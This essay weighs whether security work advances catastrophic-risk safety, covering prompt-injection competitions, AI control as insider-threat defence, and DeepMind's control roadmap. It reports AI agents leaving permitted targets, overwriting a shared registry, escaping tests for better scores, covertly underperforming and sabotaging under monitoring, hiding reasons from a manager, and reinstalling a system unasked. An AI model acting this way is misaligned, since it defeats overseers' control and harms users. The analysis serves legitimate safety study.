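When investors are eager to fund defences for AI agents, someone will probably build the obvious products even if a safety-motivated founder doesn't. She could still make a difference by building a product that other founders overlook or, as the influence thesis proposes, by using her company's position in ways they wouldn't.

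### Models that find flaws

AI models that can find flaws in software may reduce the need for security staff who search for flaws by hand, but increase the need for staff who check the models' findings and fix the real problems.

CyberSN's figures fit such a shift. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, US job advertisements for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, fell by 26.6%. Those for red teamers, who imitate a real attacker's whole campaign, fell by 12.4%. Advertisements for application security engineers, who help programmers write and repair secure software, rose by 9.9%. But CyberSN doesn't say why, and advertisements were falling across the industry long before that quarter. One quarter's change could also easily come from a few large employers.

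Surveys suggest that AI has changed security jobs more than it has eliminated them. In SANS Institute's survey, 49% of organisations said AI had reduced the time spent on manual analysis, and only 16% said it had reduced headcount. In a survey of 856 security professionals who use AI (ISC2, 2026), 56% said it had reduced the need for entry-level staff, but 53% said it was creating new entry-level opportunities. Checking takes up part of the time saved. Almost two-thirds of these professionals were spending more time reviewing the AI's output, and 89% had seen its recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisation.

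If AI does replace people more easily in future, the displacement formula will become a misleading guide to how much security a newcomer adds. Employers who can switch between staff and software respond strongly to pay, which means a high *d*. With *d* at 8 and *s* at 0.5, a newcomer would add 0.94 of a job. But her employer might otherwise have bought an AI tool to do the same work, in which case she would add hardly any security.

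A loss of entry-level work could also make experienced people scarcer later, since junior analysts have traditionally learned the trade by doing the tasks that AI now does. Among the organisations in SANS's survey whose roles had changed, 32% had reduced the number of security analysts.

### Who is hard to replace

General security engineers, who manage access, investigate alerts and keep a company's systems up to date, are the easiest to replace. Fewer of these jobs are being advertised, many employers have frozen hiring, and engineers from related fields can move in. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security-focused work after its incidents, which shows how fast a rich company can find people. The loose job market is the better evidence here, so an engineer who takes one of these jobs probably adds between a fifth and two-fifths of a job's worth of work that would not otherwise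 be done. She would add less if her employer has fixed its headcount, and more if she has years of experience.

An adversarial machine-learning researcher studies how attackers fool AI models and how to stop them. Such researchers take years to train, and employers have only recently begun to compete for them in large numbers, so the tight market is a closer match. She might add 0.7 to 0.9 of a job for the next year or two, and less as students and engineers retrain. But AI safety groups want the same skills, for example to find out whether a model can deceive the system that monitors it. They would lose about as much from her departure as a commercial employer would gain from her arrival. She therefore can't use replaceability to choose between the jobs, and has to compare how much each kind of work lowers catastrophic risk.

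The rarest workers understand both security and catastrophic risk. They might know how to protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service and also how a misaligned model could abuse its access to them. An employer who can't find such a person usually leaves the post empty, so supply and demand is a poor model for these workers. 80,000 Hours gives the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that struggled to find staff who met its very specific criteria, and concludes that taking such a job increases the number of filled jobs by close to one.

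That argument applies to jobs that need both kinds of expertise. If she sells defences against prompt injection, her employer uses only her security expertise, and a good adversarial researcher could have done the work. By taking that job, she deprives the neglected field of almost a whole person's work while adding only a fraction of that to the commercial field. Of the three, she has the weakest case for taking an ordinary security job and the strongest case for taking an unusual one, such as designing internal controls for an AI developer that hasn't yet had an alarming incident.

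The effect of a newcomer's choice also depends on what the person she displaces does instead. A general engineer who loses the job to her will probably find other software work, with no effect on catastrophic risk. If she joins a company like Apollo Research, the person she displaces may also be motivated by safety and take a neglected job instead. In that case, her choice would take much less away from the neglected work.

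### Whether people come back

The influence thesis holds only if people who gain standing in commercial security later return to catastrophic-risk work, or at least start asking for catastrophe-specific measures. No published study appears to track whether they do. The large workforce surveys mostly cover staffing, skills and budgets, and LinkedIn career histories show where people worked but not why.

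Much depends on how likely people are to return to direct work. Suppose an engineer has ten working years before the most important decisions about AI, and spends the first three in commercial security. If she has a 50% chance of returning, she must be about 2.9 times as effective in the remaining seven years to match, on average, ten years of direct work. She would need to be about 1.6 times as effective with a 90% chance of returning, and about seven times with a 20% chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out any good that her security work does in itself. It also assumes that nobody leaves neglected work, which is too favourable to the diversion thesis.

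Organisations' moves are easier to see, and most of the visible ones have been towards commerce. Apollo and Luthien began as non-profits and became companies. Irregular, an AI security company, started with a grant for work on catastrophic risk and later raised venture capital. AE Studio planned to go the other way, from consulting into alignment. These cases are too few to show how often organisations make such moves, and a company can keep its original aims after changing how it raises money.

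Grant-makers and training programmes could collect better evidence fairly cheaply through a yearly survey asking the people they have supported where they work, what they work on and what they have asked their employers to do. The survey would need to include people who never left catastrophic-risk work, because someone who returns to it after three years in security may have been unusually committed from the start.

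## What prompt injection research has won

Adversarial machine-learning researchers are hard to replace, and a few of them have gained positions from which they could ask for measures specific to catastrophic risks. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board and chairs the committee that can halt the release of a new model. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them and has worked with the British and American governments on prompt injection. If the influence thesis is right, this field should be one of the easiest places to find evidence for it.

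### The spring 2025 competition

Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents for prizes totalling $171,800. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sponsored the competition along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan designed 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and rules for the agent to follow. In one, a medical assistant had to protect patients' records from other patients. Competitors tried to make the agents leak secrets, adopt harmful goals, produce banned content or take forbidden actions. They attacked 22 models without knowing which was which. Software judged the attempts first, and staff from AISI and its American counterpart settled difficult appeals.

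*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 29, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the competitors targeted. The paper calls all the attempts prompt injections, but many were requests typed directly to the agent, which are closer to jailbreaks. Measured per user session rather than per attempt, instructions hidden in data succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct requests 5.7%.

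The researchers then built a test, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, from 4,700 of the successful attacks, covering all 44 scenarios. They ran it on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the share came close to 100% for most models. These rates overstate an ordinary attacker's chances, because every attack had already worked on at least one model. The researchers planned to keep the leaderboard private so that developers couldn't train their models against known attacks.

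More capable models were not reliably harder to break. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o without being correspondingly more robust, and giving models more time to reason had inconsistent effects. In the peer-reviewed version, published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Zou and colleagues concluded that developers needed substantially better defences. If general progress in AI had been solving the problem, research on prompt injection would have added little. But the research may still have been replaceable if companies would have paid for it anyway, and the list of sponsors suggests that they were already paying.

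### Attacks that hide themselves

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a three-week competition on attacking AI agents with instructions hidden in data. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates, to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives consistent figures of more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people, and reports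 at least one success against every model.

Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 200 times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the chance varied by scenario, and all the successful attacks on Opus 4.5 came in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

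The competition was also easier than a real attack, because competitors could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they needed the agent to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. But a business may run an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day, so even a low success rate could matter. The two competitions do not show a trend, because they used different models, scenarios and definitions of success.

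The results on concealment come closest to the concerns of people who worry about misaligned AI, because a misaligned agent would need to hide the consequences of its actions but would not need to obey a hidden instruction. When an attack made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action, the model's final message passed the concealment test about 53% of the time, compared with 23.7% for Opus 4.5. The researchers concluded that obeying a hidden instruction and hiding the consequences are partly separate abilities.

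Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues took this as a sign that many models share weaknesses, and called for system-level defences that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted data from directing it. The restrictions would also limit the damage from a misaligned agent, but the protection against untrusted data would not if the agent's bad aims came from its training.

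### From competitions to system cards

The US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI later that year, joined the spring competition as a co-judge on 2 April 2025, four days before the end, according to Gray Swan (2025). Three CAISI employees and two from AISI co-wrote the paper on the later competition. Both institutes receive the full set of attacks, while each developer receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. CAISI, which also runs a programme on standards for AI agents, says it will use the data to improve its own security tests.

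The competition on hidden instructions has become a regular event, with five more rounds between January and August 2026. Andy Zou, a co-founder of Gray Swan, made the commercial and scientific case for such events in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, arguing that fixed tests give developers a false sense of security because real attackers adapt.

Developers have used Gray Swan's methods in their system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on strategies that include techniques from its public competitions. According to Dziemian and colleagues, Anthropic has used Shade to evaluate its models. The developer Reflection, which publishes its models' weights, commissioned Gray Swan to test its first model, Beam, and included the results in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026).

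That report contains some of the latest robustness figures, which depend heavily on the attacker. Reflection first ran two tests of its own, in which every attack used the same template to impersonate the user. Beam carried out the attacker's instruction in 3.1% of cases in one test and 3.6% in the other. Reflection then added a short policy telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data and take orders only from the user. The rates fell to 0.3% and zero, with almost no loss of useful work.

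Shade was a harder test because it could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario and adapt as it went. Few individual attempts succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

| Test | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 people, using direct and hidden instructions | About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, and every model failed |
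| Public competition, late 2025 | 464 people, using hidden instructions | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model |
| Reflection's tests of Beam, 2026 | One fixed template for hidden instructions | 3.1% and 3.6% succeeded, or 0.3% and 0% with the written policy |
| Gray Swan's test of Beam, 2026 | Shade, which adapts its attacks | Few attempts succeeded, but most scenarios had a weakness |

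Reflection also ran the fixed attack on other companies' models. It worked on DeepSeek V4 Flash in 17.9% of cases in one test and 10% in the other, but never on the newer V4.1 Flash. Its success rate was at or near zero on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, also from Chinese developers. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. The improvement fits the diversion thesis, since these developers had an obvious commercial reason to stop a well-known attack, but it doesn't show that they would have found the harder attacks without the competitions.

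OpenAI also claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate.

### The committee Kolter chairs

OpenAI made Kolter chair of its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Sam Altman left the committee that year, which made it look more independent. By late 2025 it had four members, all on OpenAI's board, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the committee can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. Kolter described the power more mildly, as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

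Kolter's position gained legal weight in late October 2025, when OpenAI needed the cooperation of California and Delaware to adopt a corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money. In its agreements with the two states' attorneys general, OpenAI promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations. Kolter's oversight was a key part of the arrangement. He sits on the board of the non-profit that controls the company but not on the company's board. The agreement with California lets him attend all of that board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety. The only people named in the California agreement are Kolter and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

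Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. That makes them less of a new achievement, but it is harder for a company to withdraw a power it has promised to two states than one it created itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small policy non-profit that has often criticised OpenAI, thought Kolter was well suited to the job but was less sure that the commitments would be more than "words on paper".

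### What is known of its part in the 2026 delays

OpenAI restricted or delayed several models in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to prompt injection. In July, the company described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model had failed in ways that earlier tests did not catch, so the company paused access until it had added monitoring of the model's whole course of action.

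Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements after Astra's possible critical cyber capabilities came to light in August. A significant number of Astra projects stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", in a remark quoted on the blog thezvi. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its large training run but still held back some smaller ones.

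At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors. He gives OpenAI some credit but objects to a private company making such decisions alone.

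The committee may have ordered these delays, approved them or only heard about them. Its proceedings are confidential, and in 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release. By 10 September 2026, he had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same report describes the committee as having the final say over releases, including Astra's, which would mean that it at least allowed Astra to go ahead.

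In its public explanations, OpenAI cites its own staff and tests. An outsider would expect to see this whether the committee had done nothing or had set a standard that the staff then applied.

The committee also gained a member whose main concern is loss of control. Paul Christiano helped develop a standard method of training chatbots from human ratings while at OpenAI, then left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether models could threaten the people who make them. He joined OpenAI's non-profit board on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns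 of catastrophic risks* that Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks after Christiano arrived. He could have influenced the decision, but the model's poor test results are enough to explain it.

### Kolter's two roles

Kolter has a conflict of interest, because Gray Swan does business with OpenAI, whose conduct his committee is supposed to judge, and with OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI sponsored the spring 2025 competition, and three of its employees helped write the paper on a later competition. Kolter was a senior author of that paper, which ranked OpenAI's models against those of Anthropic, Google, Meta and others.

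The conflict could make Kolter lenient with OpenAI, because Gray Swan might lose a sponsor if he were strict. It could also lead him to favour requirements for more outside testing, which would bring Gray Swan more work, even if another kind of safeguard would do more good. Gray Swan's access to OpenAI's rivals is another difficulty, since the spring competition included models that developers had not yet released. None of this shows that Kolter has acted improperly, and his expertise would be hard to find in someone with no ties to the industry. An ordinary precaution would be for him to recuse himself from OpenAI's decisions about hiring Gray Swan or relying on its results.

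Kolter's conflict of interest also makes it harder to use his case as evidence that commercial security work wins influence for catastrophic-risk measures. If the committee did demand more testing for prompt injection, outsiders would struggle to tell whether he was using his influence for safety or helping a market in which he has a stake.

### Hijacked agents and misaligned ones

In its written policy, Reflection warns Beam against instructions that arrive through Beam's tools, but the policy can do little if Beam itself takes harmful steps to finish the user's task.

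Gray Swan has started to test for such choices. In its Reward Hacking Bench, an agent can complete a task honestly or by crossing a boundary it has been told about, for example by stealing a password or harming an outsider through a shared service. In five attempts, Beam never followed an instruction planted in a document to leak data. It also stayed within its permitted targets in all five runs of a hacking exercise that it could solve that way. When it could finish the exercise only by leaving those targets, it did so in four of five runs. When it could unblock its work only by overwriting a shared software registry, which would harm other users, it did so in three of five runs.

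These samples are so small that an agent obeying planted instructions 30% of the time would have about a 17% chance of passing all five tests. But the results fit the wider pattern of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests to get a better score, not because an outsider had hijacked them.

Better resistance to hijacking may also come with new control problems. In the overview where it reported Astra's improvement on prompt injection, OpenAI also said that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being noticed, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. However, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules in OpenAI's tests.

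OpenAI now monitors Astra for misalignment in customers' tool-using tasks as well as its own. In November it also announced Control Room, which it describes on its *Safety* news page as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Both are closer to catastrophe-specific measures than defences against prompt injection are, though customers also benefit when someone stops an agent from deleting their files. OpenAI introduced its monitoring of long-running models because of failures it had seen itself, and there is no public sign that Gray Swan or Kolter asked for it.

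The Reward Hacking Bench is therefore the best example of prompt injection research leading to work on misaligned agents. Gray Swan, which became known for hijacking tests, persuaded Reflection to let it look for the more serious problem of misalignment, and Reflection published the unflattering results. But Gray Swan only got Reflection to measure the problem, not to add a safeguard against it. Because Beam's weights are public, Reflection also can't make everyone who runs the model keep a safeguard.

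### Answers to the five questions

Customers paid for the work. AI developers sponsored the competitions, and Reflection commissioned tests from Gray Swan. Some of the researchers also have ties to catastrophic-risk work. Zou, for example, is affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with such risks. It is less certain whether Kolter counts as safety-motivated. He told O'Brien that his committee was "not just talking about existential concerns", and he gave hijacked agents, stolen weights, weapons, cyberattacks and users' mental health as examples, but not a model with harmful aims of its own.

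The work brought Gray Swan new positions, including a research partnership with CAISI and a regular role in testing frontier models. AISI's support is a weaker example of influence gained through the work, because AISI was a sponsor from the start. CAISI was already studying agent hijacking before the spring competition ended, so it was a natural partner for whoever was collecting the most data.

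Kolter became chair in 2024, too early for either competition to have won him the position. His earlier academic research on attacking models is a more likely reason, and customers had not bought that research. He also knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend the company's launch party in 2015. Christiano reached the same committee through alignment research and his history at OpenAI, without selling security to anyone.

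There is little public evidence on whether anyone used these positions to ask for a catastrophe-specific measure. In its papers, Gray Swan asks for better defences against hijacking, which businesses also want. Kolter may have asked for much more in private. Because of his committee's confidentiality, the lack of public requests is only weak evidence against the influence thesis.

The most binding measure is the committee's authority to halt releases for safety reasons, which OpenAI has promised two states it will preserve. Few customers would request such a power, and it could prevent a catastrophe if the committee used it well. Kolter's reputation may have helped make the arrangement credible to the attorneys general. But they could make demands because OpenAI needed their agreement, and the committee already existed, so they would probably have obtained something similar with another respected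 chair.

OpenAI would probably have adopted most of its 2026 measures against misaligned agents anyway, because its models kept misbehaving. So prompt injection research has probably improved ordinary agent security, but we can say only that it may have made catastrophic-risk measures more likely. The committee could make the second effect much easier to judge by publishing how many releases it has delayed and whether the reason was misuse, hijacking or misalignment. It could do this without revealing anything about the models.

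## Presenting misaligned AI as an insider threat

Prompt injection research deals mainly with outsiders who hijack an AI agent. AI control researchers worry more about an agent that works against the company using it, even though nobody has hijacked it. A company's head of security may find that idea speculative, but she already plans for a systems administrator who secretly works for a competitor. Control researchers therefore present misaligned AI as an insider threat. Like the administrator, the agent has legitimate access that it could use to do harm.

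Presenting misaligned AI as an insider threat requires listeners to accept less than most arguments about AI catastrophe do. A head of security limits what administrators can do even though she thinks nearly all of them are honest, and she can treat an AI agent with the same access in the same way.

### Two groups with the same idea

Redwood Research chose the name "AI control" for its work. In *AI Control*, its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris (2024), described plans to promote it and told his audience how they could help. Four months later, he took the argument to security specialists in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (Shlegeris, 2025). He said he had looked for similar problems in bridge building, coastguard patrols, cryptography and books on how to prevent coups, but thought that how computer security handles insider threats was by far the most relevant.

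One of his examples was a researcher at the Chinese technology company ByteDance who had apparently sabotaged colleagues' code and then attended the meetings where they tried to work out what was wrong. An AI doing research inside an AI company would need similar access, which the company would grant a person only after careful vetting.

Shlegeris also explained why companies would give agents so much freedom. The first version of an agent he wrote for his own use asked him to approve each command. He removed that step because an agent that needs attention every five seconds saves no time. Later he asked the agent to connect to another machine. It connected, then reinstalled the operating system without being asked and left the machine unable to start.

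In *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*, he and Steve Kelly, a former FBI agent, discussed the government's experience with insider threats. Kelly explained that US agencies vet people before hiring them, limit and monitor their access afterwards, and need plans for when someone betrays them anyway. Insider threat teams assume a traitor is already present and look for signs of one. Kelly advised keeping such a team somewhat independent of the security department, as companies do with auditors. The government made these teams standard across its agencies after Chelsea Manning leaked secret files to WikiLeaks, and was still carrying out the reforms when Edward Snowden's leaks occurred.

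Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer reached the same idea from the security side. Martin used to run the British government's agency for protective security, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. RUSI published their *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* in January 2025, a month before Shlegeris's talk to security specialists. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and point out that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They complain that security practitioners were mostly not thinking about AI, and that AI experts were mostly not thinking about insider risk.

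AI safety research had nevertheless reached Martin and Mercer. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a longer paper, lists known examples of AI insiders, including an experiment in which a model acted on an illegal stock tip and hid its reasons from its manager. Marius Hobbhahn was one of the researchers on that experiment, when Apollo Research was still a non-profit. The experiment gave the two security specialists a concrete example to write about, though nobody had sold them anything.

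Security companies soon used the same language for ordinary business reasons. Today's General Counsel's *AI Agents Are an Emerging Insider Risk Companies Can’t Ignore* (2026) reports that in January the security chief of Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor, called agents a significant insider threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, puts misaligned actions first among the security challenges from agents. But most companies had not changed how they classified agents. In a survey described in SecurityBuzz's *AI Is Reshaping Risk Faster Than Strategy Can Catch Up*, although 44% of respondents expected agents to increase the risk of data theft, only 19% classed them as equivalent to human insiders.

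### Where the comparison holds

Insider risk doesn't require bad intentions, so the term can cover an AI agent even if the agent is just a tool, like a script, with no intentions to guard against, as an IT professional objected after reading one of Shlegeris's essays. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government's definition covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An employee who leaks a secret by accident is an insider risk, and so is an agent that deletes a database because it misunderstood its task.

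The table combines points from Martin and Mercer, Shlegeris and Kelly.

| Measure for employees | Nearest equivalent for AI agents | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before hiring | Tests of honesty and ability, with the developer's documentation serving as a CV | A model has no debts, travel or past employers to investigate |
| Access limited to the job | Access limited to the task | Agents often need far more data than a person does |
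| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | Review by people and other AI models | Agents work faster, and their normal behaviour is less familiar |
| Sting operations | Staged opportunities to misbehave | Models can face many more of them |
| Moving a suspect to a harmless job | Withdrawing the model's access | Every copy of the model may be suspect |
| Deterrence | Deterring outsiders who might manipulate the agent | It is unclear whether anyone could hold a model accountable |

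Some differences between AI models and human employees help the defender. A company can run stings on a model far more often than on a person. Kelly said that running one on a randomly chosen employee would be highly unusual, because stings are expensive and employees have constitutional rights. Shlegeris compared an AI system to an employee who lives for a million years, a thousand of which a company could spend on stings. The same share of a forty-year career would be about two weeks. An AI company can also, in principle, inspect everything its models read and write, whereas a human spy can leave the office and meet a handler.

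Personnel security measures have limits even where they carry over to AI. Martin and Mercer admit that many of the field's customs have little evidence behind them, and that practitioners still struggle to identify early signs of a human insider. Psychologists have studied people for more than a century, but there is no comparable body of research on AI models.

Most known human insiders turned against their employers after joining, so vetting alone would have missed them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes a stronger claim about AI, that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". This is true only because the survey defines such an agent as one that behaves well whenever it is tested. A less capable schemer might misbehave during a test, so testing is still worthwhile. The survey's conclusion that companies need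 to keep monitoring deployed agents doesn't depend on this definition.

### An insider's access and an outsider's numbers

Shlegeris thinks AI agents combine the hardest features of two familiar security problems. Companies protect themselves from users with fixed, automatic rules. For example, nothing a Facebook user types into a new post should reveal a stranger's private messages. Such rules can work because users, though numerous, need little access. Engineers need much more, and companies rely on other people to approve their sensitive commands and review their code. This is practical because there are few enough engineers, and a company can fire or prosecute one who misbehaves. Agents that do engineers' work may need an engineer's access and be as numerous as users.

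Shlegeris said that security staff at AI companies often expect to treat agents as outsiders, confined to small, locked-down systems. He thought agents probably couldn't do their jobs that way. Several readers with IT experience were more optimistic. One thought that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit from an agent with no more than 20% of the access. Another pointed out that an agent, unlike a person, wouldn't quit if it had to request permission a thousand times a day. If these readers are right, ordinary security practice would remove much of the danger, which would support the overlap view.

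Agents are also less independent of one another than employees are. A company with 100 programmers can fire a reckless one and lose 1% of its team. If 100 agents run on the same model and one does something alarming, the company has reason to distrust the other 99. Organisations normally assume that a few of their staff are spies, not 99% of them. The Hugging Face hack shows that agents can misbehave together, although those agents were not trying to take over.

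The comparison can also separate human and AI insiders too sharply. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares British government guidance on insider risk with a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. The safety case assumed that the AI was misaligned and relied on monitoring and other controls to limit the harm. It left out the possibility that the AI would influence employees or teach a malicious employee new skills. The guidance revealed this omission because people who manage human insiders are used to conspiracies.

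Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, therefore go too far when they call the risks from AI models and human staff "functionally indistinguishable". Their stronger, practical point is that most US insider-threat rules refer to a "person" or "personnel", so an agency could follow the rules exactly and never check what its AI agents are doing.

### Google DeepMind's roadmap

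The clearest adoption of the idea is Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap, published on 18 June 2026. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes a 35-page technical report on policing the agents that the company uses in its own research organisation. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, and John "Four" Flynn, its vice president of security and privacy, explained the report to Kahn. "We borrow a lot from security," Shah told him, though he added that AI is systematically different from humans.

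The roadmap assumes, for planning purposes, that a capable agent may be misaligned and may try to escape oversight. It covers three kinds of harm:

- loss of control, for example when a model runs where nobody is monitoring it
- sabotage of the company's work, including its safety research
- direct harm, such as stealing model weights or destroying important systems

DeepMind modelled its catalogue of these threats on ATT&CK, the American non-profit MITRE's widely used list of hackers' methods. A security team can therefore analyse a misaligned agent much as it would a criminal gang.

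The roadmap proposes about 15 safeguards, including activity logs, monitoring by other AI systems and limits on access. The safeguards become stricter as models get better at evading detection and can do more damage. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, staff can review low-risk, reversible actions afterwards, but the most dangerous actions require a system that blocks them before they happen.

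Flynn expects some familiar rules to need replacing. Companies usually base an employee's permissions on their role, so a receptionist can't do what a systems administrator can. An AI agent may do parts of many people's jobs, and it may not be clear whom it is working for. Flynn wants its permissions to change with each task.

DeepMind had already built a prototype monitor and used it to analyse about a million tasks by coding agents. Most of the behaviour it flagged came from agents misunderstanding instructions or being too eager to achieve the user's goal, rather than from hostility. Kelly had similarly said that most minor security violations by government employees come from trying to get the job done.

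This finding supports the overlap view, because overeager agents are a problem for ordinary customers too. DeepMind used what it had learned to build a live monitor that can catch accidental data deletion by Gemini Spark, one of its agents. But a monitor that catches such mistakes may still miss careful sabotage. Shah gave the example of an agent that hides flaws in the results it presents, which the roadmap lists among the hardest harms to detect.

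The million tasks are also weak evidence of how future models will behave. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* (2026) mentions a separate test of Gemini, published in May, that gave the model staged opportunities to misbehave in a real internal setting. The test found no scheming unless the prompts encouraged it, for example by giving the model hidden goals.

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that using AIs to monitor other AIs stops working if a monitor protects another AI by not reporting it (Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*).

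### Whether control deserves the effort

Even if control researchers won this adoption, it would matter only as much as control itself does. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argues that scheming by the first very useful AI systems is a small part of the risk. He expects most of the danger to come later, from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Companies hope that the earlier systems will work out how to make superintelligence safe. Wentworth mainly fears that these systems will produce "slop", research that looks right but isn't, and that a company will believe it and go ahead with building superintelligence. This could happen without any AI intending to deceive anyone, and no insider-threat programme would prevent it.

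Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but was not persuaded that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thought that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly useful, and that people who wanted to ignore the problem should have to show why it wasn't one. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* goes further and favors dividing researchers about equally between control and alignment. Eight months after his essay, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their central disagreement but hadn't argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

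One reader tried to resolve the question with invented numbers. Suppose early AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% risk. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Spending a billion dollars on control halves the first risk and raises the chance of survival to 0.95%. Spending the same money on alignment cuts the second risk to 98% and raises the chance to 1.8%. The reader concluded that both are worth funding, and that Wentworth was therefore wrong.

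By those numbers, however, money spent on alignment does 18 times as much good as money spent on control, which supports Wentworth's view of what the next researcher should work on. Alignment does better because almost all the assumed risk is in the second stage. If each stage carried a 10% risk and a billion dollars could halve either one, control and alignment would be equally good investments.

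Another objection is that control makes a dangerous deployment look manageable. In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a critic feared that companies would use controlled AIs mainly to build more capable ones, and would put off deciding what to do about those. Calling misaligned AI an insider threat could make this worse, because companies already accept the risk of employee fraud and keep hiring. A board that hears about misaligned AI in the same terms may accept that risk too.

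Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, shared part of this concern. He worried that an AI company might mistake control for alignment and become less careful. Redwood chose the word "control" partly because it suggests a need for continued vigilance. Greenblatt also hoped that outsiders would enforce the necessary standards. The comparison with government can also justify inconvenient measures. Kelly worked in a secure office every day of the COVID pandemic and could not bring his phone inside. A company that took the insider comparison as seriously would accept much more disruption than most technology firms do.

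Some critics also object on moral grounds that control could mean surveillance and forced labour for AI systems whose interests matter. A defender replied that the techniques mostly block an AI's attempts to take over, and that developers should also learn what their models want and consider paying them for their work.

### What earned the adoption

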